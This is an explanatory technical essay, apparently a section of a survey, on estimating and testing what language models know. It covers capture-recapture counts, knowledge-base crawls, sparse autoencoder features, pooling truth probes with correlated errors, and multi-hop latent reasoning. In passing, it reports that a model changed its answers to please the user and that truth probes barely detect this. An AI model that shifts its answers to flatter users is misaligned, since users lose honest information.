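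Li and colleagues chose $t = 100$ because the estimates had mostly stopped growing by about $t = 80$. But the formula levels off whatever the data, so the plateau doesn't show that the model had no more knowledge to draw out. As $t$ grows, the weights approach fixed values, which for $k = 8$ are 8, −28, 56, −70, 56, −28, 8 and −1.

Estimates of how much text a model has memorised can fall far below what a larger sample reveals. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) counted the different 50-token passages that open models repeated word for word from their training data. Capture-recapture gave totals that were much too low, because some passages are far more likely to appear than others. They then applied a Good-Turing method to a billion tokens of output from GPT-Neo 6B and estimated about 3.6 million passages, but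 found over 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text. Pythia 1.4B also produced more memorised passages than the larger GPT-Neo 6B at first, but fewer once enough text had been generated.

In principle, there is no final total to estimate, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities never gives exactly zero. With unlimited sampling and no cut-off for unlikely tokens, a model would eventually write the name of every theorem in the reference databases, mostly by accident. KnowSum's total is therefore an estimate of how many verified names one prompt would elicit, at one sampling setting and within 100 times the original number of replies. This is a reasonable measure of how varied a model's correct answers are, but a model that knows a thousand theorems and always lists the same twenty would score very badly.

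### Listing a model's facts on a large scale

A researcher can also try to draw out as much of a model's knowledge as possible, instead of estimating what has not appeared. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) introduced GPTKB, a method that prompts a model for short statements about one subject, picks out the names in them, and repeats this for each name. The first crawl began with the engineer Vannevar Bush and collected 101 million statements from GPT-4o-mini for about $3,500. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected about 100 million from GPT-4.1 for $14,000.

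Raw counts like these depend on how the researcher treats names. One fact may appear twice if "New York City" and "The Big Apple" count as different subjects, and facts about "Munich" the city and *Munich* the film get mixed up if the two count as the same subject. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) had the model sort out such names during the crawl, using a description of each subject. The crawl produced 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million subjects, and 128 different names referred to the United States. When people checked 200 of the statements against the web, 94.5% were true and 2% were false.

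If that sample is representative, the crawl drew out about 36 million true statements. This is a lower bound on what the model can produce, because a better prompt might have drawn out more. The 2024 paper makes this point, and *GPTKB Studio* (2026) repeats it for a tool that lets anyone run such a crawl. The accuracy figure applies only to the statements that appeared and doesn't measure what share of the model's knowledge they cover.

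Repeated crawls allow a capture-recapture estimate. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, asked GPT-4.1-mini about ancient Babylon in ten identical crawls that found an average of about 1,670 names each. Two crawls typically shared about 830 names, a third of all the names that appeared in either. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives an estimated total of $1{,}670^2/830$, or about 3,400 names.

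This estimate has errors in both directions. The names with the most information on Wikidata, a public database, recurred far more often than those missing from it, which lowers the estimate. "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk" count as different names, which raises it. If names with nearly the same meaning count as matches, about 58% of each crawl recurs in another, and the estimate drops to about 2,900. None of these figures separates real Babylonian names from invented ones.

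Some models never finished their crawls. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout had listed about 440,000 names connected with Babylon, including the Central Bank of Iraq, which dates from 1947. In Italian, GPT-4.1-mini kept adding slight variations on names it had already given, such as the government of Elam and the government of Elam during the Babylonian period. A model that knows little can therefore produce a long list. The number of statements it lists is a lower bound on its knowledge only after someone has removed the duplicates and made-up statements.

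### Inventories of internal features

Researchers have also tried to list what a model represents internally. They do this with sparse autoencoders, which were also used to find features for known and unknown entities. The features an autoencoder learns make up its dictionary, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as a city or a famous person. If the dictionary were complete, it could serve as an inventory of the model's concepts.

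In 2024, an early dictionary built for Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model, had 34 million features, of which about 12 million were ever active. It had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could name all of them, and many individual streets, when asked. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in text. Common chemical elements almost always had one, and rare elements usually did not. Including a concept that appeared once in a billion tokens would have required a dictionary with about a billion active features.

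The states can contain information that has no feature of its own, because several broader features can identify something together. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would be enough to identify New York City.

Capture-recapture seems well suited to this problem because a second dictionary is easy to train and compare with the first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. For a small model, Pythia 160M, 42% of the roughly 33,000 features in one dictionary had a close match in the other. The Lincoln-Petersen formula then gives an estimate of about 78,000 features in total for the model.

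Training more dictionaries shows that this number can't be trusted. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in any new dictionary, only about 1% of the features in one dictionary would be absent from all of eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries and found that about 35% of the features in each were unique to it. Larger dictionaries also overlapped less, and two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them.

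Unequal chances of capture could explain some of this, but there may be no fixed set of features to count. In the Claude dictionaries, a single feature for San Francisco became two in a dictionary four times as large and eleven in the largest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that recur between dictionaries carry most of the information needed to rebuild the states and predict the next word. The other features each have little effect alone, but together they reflect structure that does recur. Each dictionary divides that structure into features differently, so counting the features in any one dictionary would not measure the structure itself.

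## Combining several probes of the same fact

Researchers often measure a single fact more than once. They might train probes at five layers of a model to classify a statement as true or false, and find that all five agree. The more often the probes make the same mistakes, the less this agreement adds to one probe's result.

### Adding log-odds

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be two probes' verdicts on a statement. By Bayes' rule,

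$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid r_1,r_2)}{P(\text{false}\mid r_1,r_2)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(r_1,r_2\mid \text{true})}{P(r_1,r_2\mid \text{false})} .$$

Under conditional independence of errors, the last fraction splits into one factor for each probe. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the pooling rule:

$$\text{log-odds after both} = \text{log-odds before} + \log\frac{P(r_1\mid \text{true})}{P(r_1\mid \text{false})} + \log\frac{P(r_2\mid \text{true})}{P(r_2\mid \text{false})} .$$

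A probe's output probability already reflects the share of true statements in its training data. Adding the log-odds of $k$ such outputs counts that share $k$ times, so one has to subtract its log-odds $k-1$ times. If half the training statements were true, the share's log-odds are zero and no correction is needed.

Suppose half of all statements are true, and two probes are each right 80% of the time on true and false statements alike. Both classify a new statement as true. One probe alone gives odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, that the statement is true. If the probes' errors are independent, the two together give odds of 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%.

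Correlated errors make it more likely that both probes are wrong. For error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and an error correlation of $\rho$, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

If the two probes' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are wrong is $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.12$. The chance that both are right also rises by 0.08, from 0.64 to 0.72. The odds that a shared answer is right are then 0.72 to 0.12, or 6 to 1, and the probability falls to 86%. If one probe duplicates the other, the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the probability at 80%.

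Two probes that are each 80% accurate are no more accurate together than one alone, even if their errors are independent. Both are right 64% of the time. They disagree 32% of the time, and the researcher then has to guess, which gives the right answer in half of those cases. Overall accuracy is therefore $64\% + 16\% = 80\%$. With two probes, however, the researcher can tell which verdicts are more reliable, because those on which the probes agree are more likely to be right. A majority vote among three such probes with independent errors would raise accuracy to about 90%.

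Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much less reliable agreement between models is than it would be if their errors were independent. He asked nine language models from seven families how one sentence relates to another, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their written answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of these, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Kohli applies the same clustering correction as for related questions in a sample, which makes the nine votes worth only $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39)$, or about 2.2, independent votes. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.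 But he found a similar figure, 2.0, on a test of choosing the better of two responses.

### Why probes of one model share errors

Once the text is fixed, a model computes its internal states without any randomness. Let $H^{\ell}$ be the states at all positions after layer $\ell$. The next layer computes $H^{\ell+1}$ from $H^{\ell}$ alone, so it cannot hold any information about the truth $Y$ that $H^{\ell}$ lacks:

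$$I(Y; H^{\ell+1}) \le I(Y; H^{\ell}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The state at a single position can still gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from earlier positions.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost all settings of a model's weights, two different texts never produce exactly the same state at the last token. It also reports billions of comparisons on six models, none of which found a match. The last state therefore identifies the whole text, so someone with unlimited computing power could work out every other state from that one alone.

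Real probes lack this power, so using another layer can help them by making the same information easier to read. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that linear probes could judge the truth of simple statements about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, but needed much later layers for arithmetic. However, a later layer does not provide independent evidence. If a model has learned something false, the error may affect the states at every layer, and agreement between the layers will not reveal it.

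Probes can also share a confound in their training data. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At layers 4 to 10, the AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. Pooling the probes from those seven layers would have produced strong agreement on the wrong answers. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

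*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar confound. If the true answer is also the answer the instructions call for in every training example, a probe cannot learn to tell truth from compliance with the instructions. Adding examples in which the two answers differ would help, but probing more layers would not, because the same labels would still fit both properties.

Probing a different model avoids the shared computation, but the probes still share many errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of probes across 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Their simplest probes used the difference between the average state for true claims and the average state for false ones. The researchers compared these probes with the models' own yes-no answers, adjusting the threshold so that both methods accepted the same number of claims. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for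 the probes and 0.25 for the answers. Both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for both models' answers. Almost all of this improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy.

Choosing models from different families lowered the probes' error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with logistic probes it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some of the correlation came from fitting both probes to the same examples. When Gorbett and colleagues fitted them to separate halves of the data, the correlation fell by 0.04 for logistic probes but not for the simpler probes.

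### What a second readout adds

The chain rule for information separates what one readout reveals from what another adds to it. For readouts $A$ and $B$,

$$I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; B \mid A).$$

The last term is how much $B$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows $A$. In the example with two 80%-accurate probes, one verdict gives 0.28 bits of information about whether the statement is true, out of a possible 1 bit. A second verdict adds 0.18 bits if the errors are independent, 0.06 if their correlation is 0.5, and nothing if it duplicates the first.

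A probe that is useless alone can also add a lot when combined with another. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) distinguishes redundant information, which two sources both contain, from synergistic information, which is available only from the two together. If negated and affirmative statements are equally likely to be true, a probe that detects the word "not" gives no information about whether a statement is true. Combined with one of the early-layer probes that get negated statements backwards, it shows when to reverse that probe's verdict. The researcher would need a rule that uses one score to decide how to interpret the other, because adding the two scores would not reverse the verdict.

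Mutual information allows for unlimited computation, which makes it a poor guide to what a probe can use. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, compare an encrypted document with its plain text. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but only the plain text is useful to an ordinary reader. They therefore measure uncertainty by the lowest average loss that a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as linear ones, can reach:

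$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid A) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_A(Y)\big],$$

where $f_A(Y)$ is the probability that probe $f$, given $A$, assigns to the correct label. The usable information that $B$ adds is then $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid A) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid A,B)$.

To estimate how much $B$ adds to $A$, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on $A$ and $B$ together, train another on $A$ with zeros in place of $B$, and take the difference between their scores on test data. Comparing a probe on $B$ alone with a probe on $A$ alone can mislead, because if $B$ held only the information missing from $A$, its probe might score worse and make $B$ appear worthless.

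In RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, ordinary comparisons suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Conditional probing, with the vector for the bare word as $A$, showed that only the part one could infer from the word itself had faded. The part that came from the rest of the sentence remained usable much deeper in the model.

For truth probes, $A$ can be either an existing probe's score or the whole state the probe reads. Using the score shows what $B$ adds to that probe, while using the whole state shows what $B$ adds to everything that probes of the same kind can extract from that state.

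### Perpendicular directions with correlated scores

Researchers sometimes take perpendicular probe directions as a sign that two probes measure different things. But a probe's score is $s = w \cdot h$, so the relation between two scores also depends on how the states vary. If $\mu$ is the average state and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the states, then

$$\text{cov}(s_1, s_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[w_1^{\top}(h-\mu)(h-\mu)^{\top}w_2\big] = w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2 .$$

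Perpendicular directions have $w_1^{\top}w_2 = 0$. This guarantees uncorrelated scores only if the states vary equally in all directions.

Suppose a state consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 9 and 1. The directions $w_1 = (1, 1)$ and $w_2 = (1, -1)$ are perpendicular, but their scores have a covariance of $9 - 1 = 8$. Each score has a variance of $9 + 1 = 10$, so the correlation is 0.8, because both scores mostly reflect the first number. The directions $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ are far from perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.8, but the covariance of their scores is $9 - 9 = 0$.

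To pool probes, the researcher has to calculate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of their scores separately for true and false statements. Across all statements, two good probes will correlate simply because both track the truth. Even zero correlation does not guarantee independence unless the scores are jointly Gaussian.

If the states are Gaussian, with the same covariance $\Sigma$ for true and false statements and a difference of $\delta$ between their means, the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ give the highest AUROC of any score (*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, 2026). The covariance also matters in practice. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), using $\delta$ alone to detect wrong answers gave an average AUROC of 0.834, while logistic probes, which can adjust for the covariance, reached 0.952.

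The same formula shows how to discount correlated probes. If $k$ equally accurate probes have Gaussian scores with a correlation of $r$ between each pair, and the prior odds are even, then

$$\text{pooled log-odds} = \frac{\text{sum of the separate log-odds}}{1 + (k-1)\,r} .$$

If two probes with Gaussian scores each give odds of 4 to 1, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, together they give odds of $16^{1/1.5}$, or about 6.3 to 1. This is a probability of about 86%, the same as in the earlier example with yes-no verdicts.

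### One truth direction or several

A probe can contribute to a combined result only if it works on the kind of statement being tested. Many researchers have therefore asked whether models represent truth the same way across subjects and tasks.

Some early results were encouraging. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on affirmative and negated statements about the locations of cities, then tested them on negated statements about Spanish translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the probes scored 96% and 99% on two sizes of Llama 2, while a classifier using only the wording scored 50%, no better than guessing. Wording therefore cannot explain why the probes worked on the new topic.

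Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tried a wider range of tasks. For each of four models, they trained a probe on each of ten datasets to detect the model's errors, then tested it on the other nine. Most scores were better than chance, but they rarely beat a simple measure based on the model's output logits. Probes transferred better between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts or using common sense. They concluded that truthfulness is "skill-specific" and that models have several distinct ways of representing it.

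Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that most pairs of probe directions from seven datasets had a cosine below 0.5. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* also reports nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks. But in the 3,584-dimensional states that Azizian and colleagues used, two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even a cosine of 0.4 would indicate considerable overlap. Their transfer tests are stronger evidence that the directions differ between tasks, because probes trained on all but one of the datasets did substantially worse on the remaining one than a probe trained for it.

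Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, replaced the ordinary cosine with one that takes the covariance into account:

$$\frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^{\top}\Sigma\, w_2}} .$$

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A close relationship is expected, since a probe whose scores closely match a good probe's must also be good. The result therefore mainly shows that the ordinary cosine can be badly misleading.

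In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. They almost completely failed to detect cases where the model had changed its answer to please the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. But a single probe trained on all these kinds of data did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues then removed that probe's direction from the model's internal states, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions were perpendicular to one another, and each separated true from false in every domain. The researchers also found directions that worked in only one domain, so a model can have both general and specialised truth directions.

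It is less clear whether a probe trained on several datasets works on an unseen one. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one dataset had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on others. Training on three datasets raised the AUROC on a fourth by 0.23 to 0.42 in the reported cases, in contrast to what Azizian and colleagues found. Transfer also depends on difficulty. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that count how many of two cities are in a country. Its AUROC was only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82.

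Some probes may fail to transfer to new datasets because of how researchers label their data. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, 2026) added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word was right. Each answer had an equal chance of either word, so the answer's length or style alone could not predict the label. Probes trained this way on one set of trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on a second set and 0.57 to 0.68 on a third, and beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons.

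This design does not remove every shortcut. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a non-linear probe could learn that "False" is usually correct when it follows a long answer. All three datasets test factual recall, so the results are compatible with Orgad and colleagues' view that truthfulness is skill-specific.

Probes that rely on different mechanisms may be less likely to make the same mistakes. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) describes one signal that depends on information flowing from the question to the answer, and another that comes from the answer itself. The question-based signal is more common when the model knows the fact, and the answer-based signal is more common when it does not. The two seem like good candidates for pooling, but a researcher would still have to measure whether their errors are independent.

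### Estimating accuracy without labels

It is possible to estimate how accurate several probes are without knowing any of the right answers. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method for human raters that researchers now also use for language models. The calculation is simplest when half the statements are true and each probe $i$ has the same accuracy $p_i$ on true and false ones. If the errors are independent, probes $i$ and $j$ agree with probability

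$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j), \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1).$$

Three probes give three such equations in three unknowns. If every pair agrees 68% of the time, each product is 0.36, so the values of $2p_i - 1$ are either all 0.6 or all −0.6, and the probes are either all 80% accurate or all 20% accurate. To choose between these solutions, researchers usually assume that the majority is mostly right, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) does.

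The full method allows each probe to have different error rates on true and false statements. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority verdicts, and estimates each probe's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each statement is to be true, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Two yes-no probes alone do not provide enough information to estimate these rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with just two classifiers and took the starting values from 400 human labels.

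Correlated errors make the probes agree more often, and because the method treats agreement as evidence of accuracy, it overestimates their accuracy. The table shows the estimates for three probes that are each actually 80% accurate, then the result of using those estimates to combine two verdicts of "true".

| Error correlation | Agreement between two probes | Estimated accuracy | Pooled probability using the estimate | Correct pooled probability |
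|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 91% | 99% | 86% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The false assumption of conditional independence inflates the estimated accuracies and then leads to counting the verdicts as separate evidence. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that without conditional independence, the data can only narrow the error rates to a range. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes methods that model the dependence between judges, but these methods instead require assumptions about the form of that dependence.

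Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", exactly one of which is true. If two probes each accept both statements, they share an error, so counting these cases gives a lower bound on how often both accept a false statement. On three of the datasets, however, these cases made up only 5% to 39% of the probes' shared errors. In many of the other shared errors, both probes accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which can't be distinguished from agreement on the truth without labels.

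### Fitting and testing a combination

A researcher who wants to pool probes needs labelled statements of the kind being judged, to check whether the probes' errors are independent. Suppose there are 1,000 statements and each of two probes is wrong on 200. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 40 statements. If both are wrong on 120, the error correlation is $(0.12 - 0.04)/0.16$, or 0.5. With only 50 statements, the same rates would mean six shared errors instead of the two expected under independence, and these counts are too small for a reliable estimate. The researcher should also calculate the correlation separately for true and false statements, since the pooling rule requires independence within each group.

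Once labels are available, there is no need to assume independence. A logistic regression on the probes' scores,

$$\text{log-odds} = b + a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2,$$

learns how much weight each score deserves, given its overlap with the other. The researcher should fit it on statements that neither probe saw in training. A further set of statements, with different entities and templates, is then necessary for the final test.

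An evaluation of combined probes should report their gain over the best single probe, with an error bar for the difference. The best probe should be chosen before the final test and tested on the same statements as the combination. Comparing the combination with the average probe can make pooling look useful when it isn't. In Kohli's study, a panel of nine models was 72.0% accurate on one dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighted voting and Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy it could have reached if the models' errors had been independent.

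Combining internal states can also fail to help. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the states of two models to find false claims that probes on both models had accepted as true. It had an AUROC of 0.82. A classifier that used only the better model's states scored 0.012 higher, and an ordinary truth probe scored 0.90.

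## Testing whether facts known separately can be used together

Pooling several probes strengthens the evidence about one fact. When a researcher tests two facts in separate runs, each run shows that the model can report one of them. The runs don't show how often the model has both right in the same context, or whether it can use them together.

### Bounds on joint accuracy

Suppose a model gets fact A right in 80% of contexts and fact B right in 70%. It is then wrong about A in 20% of contexts and about B in 30%. If these errors never coincide, half of the contexts contain an error, and the model has both facts right in the other half. If it is also wrong about B whenever it is wrong about A, it has both right in 70%. For accuracies $a$ and $b$, the general bounds are

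$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\le\; P(\text{both right}) \;\le\; \min(a,b).$$

If the two were independent, the joint rate would be $0.8 \times 0.7$, or 56%, but the separate scores are equally consistent with any rate between 50% and 70%.

For $n$ facts with accuracies $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the bounds become

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all right}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i .$$

The bounds on how often a model gets every fact right widen quickly as the number of facts grows. If a model gets each of ten facts right in 95% of contexts, the share of contexts in which it gets all ten right can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. With twenty such facts, the lower bound is zero.

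A researcher can measure joint accuracy directly by making two copies of each context, asking about A in one and B in the other, and counting the contexts where both answers are right. But neither copy has to use both facts. The model may do worse in a single run that needs both, as Sperling's observers did when they had to write two rows.

### The compositionality gap

To answer "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", a model needs to know who directed the film and when that person was born. Researchers call each fact a hop and call the director, whom the question does not name, the bridge entity.

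In 2022, Press and colleagues defined the "compositionality gap" as the share of such questions that a model gets wrong despite answering both parts correctly on their own. They tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and the gap persisted up to the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms the gap in newer models, including Llama 3.

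The size of the gap depends on the denominator. If a model knows both parts of 60 out of 100 questions and answers 24 of those 60 correctly, the gap is 36% of all questions but 60% of the questions whose parts it knows.

A right answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have reached it without the bridge. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give an example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer correctly because it has often seen her name near "United States", or because it guessed a common answer. They therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

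### Teaching a model two invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled out such shortcuts by inventing 693 pairs of facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the single facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the combined question, so that the models could learn to combine two facts. They used the other 243 pairs for testing.

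The models recalled the individual facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write out their steps, but they scored no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Llama and Qwen gave the right city hardly more probability than a city taken from another test question.

One possible reason is that a model passes through its layers in order, so it must identify Hay before it reaches the layers that store Hay's birthplace. But if facts were stored at random depths, the marriage would come before the birthplace about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama to store the marriages in earlier layers and the birthplaces in later ones, but this did not help. Training an intermediate state to represent the bridge entity did not help either.

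The result changed when the models met the facts in other ways.

| How the model got the two facts | Accuracy on combined questions, answering immediately |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt among facts about ten other pairs | Above chance |
| One invented and taught later, one real and known from pretraining | About 20% |

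In the last case, for example, Llama learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then had to name Scala's creator. No text could have linked the invented person to the creator, so the 20% accuracy is firm evidence that the model combined facts internally. Llama knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. The bounds above imply that it knew both facts for 64% to 65% of the questions, and it answered fewer than a third of those correctly.

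### Newer models answering without written reasoning

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested models on questions that combine real facts that rarely occur together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" A model that always gave the most common answer would score under 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
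| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the failures. A similar model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 99.7% of the single facts right, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave the models more computation but no information. Without these numbers, Gemini's two-hop score fell to 46%. Users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround. Greenblatt puts the chance that this workaround seriously inflated the scores at slightly under 10%.

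Accuracy also depends on what the model has to do with the facts. A model can look up two facts independently and add them more easily than it can use the sum to look up a third. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two numerical facts, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 89.0%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, these scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%.

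In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning switched off, and kept a question only if the model knew every fact in it. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% of four-hop questions. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three answered every two-hop question correctly. But stating the facts is not always enough. Given a list of links among 50 to 60 points, the same models could almost always name a neighbour of a given point, but named a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time.

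OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can combine longer chains of facts. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) tested it and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts, taking 540 samples from each model, none with reasoning tokens. In one prompt, the model had to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt described Belgrade only as the capital furthest down the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol never was. When the prompt also described the Danube only as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%.

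Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five hops and Sol's at two or three, but calls the study unsystematic. A failure on a longer question could mean that Astra lacks one of the added facts. Astra scored perfectly on the Belgrade version, so at least the last steps were not the obstacle.

### Why training conditions matter

A model can know two facts and be unable to combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of questions such as when someone's friend was born.

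The researchers then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the training text. Accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people rose to as much as 76%, but for everyone else it stayed at 1% to 2%. Statements that always named the friend did not help alone. The models had at most 774 million parameters, so the finding may not apply to much larger ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that their eight-layer model could answer a two-hop question if its training had included other two-hop questions that used the second fact, the one about the bridge entity, even if none had used the first. It never succeeded when only the first fact had been used this way. The model had identified the bridge entity by layer 5, but the later layers had not learned to look up a new fact from an internal representation of that entity. Training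 on single facts had only required those layers to turn an answer already found into an output.

This could also explain why Llama did better with Scala than with Hay. Ordinary text uses facts about Scala in many ways, whereas Hay's birthplace had appeared only in answers to direct questions.

Looping, which sends the states through the same layers twice, solved the problem for Zhang and colleagues, but it does not work in general. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that a looped model answered almost no questions whose bridge entity was missing from the two-hop training examples. Two versions of their own looped design answered nearly all of these questions when trained to predict only the answer. When trained to predict every token, as language models are, the design improved and then got worse, although it still recalled both facts. Subramani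 suspects that looping accounts for Astra's results, but these experiments don't settle whether it does.

More training data and more layers help models combine facts. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers needed grows linearly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat guessing on a two-hop question about birth years, even though the prompt stated all the facts in a few short sentences.

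An evaluator who teaches a model invented facts may underestimate how well it combines facts from pretraining. Testing only well-known facts can lead to an overestimate, because the model may have memorised the combined answer.

### Standards for treating an internal state as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives a related philosophical reason to look beyond single facts. It proposes four standards that an internal state should meet, each to some degree, to count as a belief.

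| Standard | What it requires | Can probing single statements test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right on matters the model should know | Yes |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and survive rewording | No, this takes negations, paraphrases and combinations |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects | Only if the statements cover many subjects |
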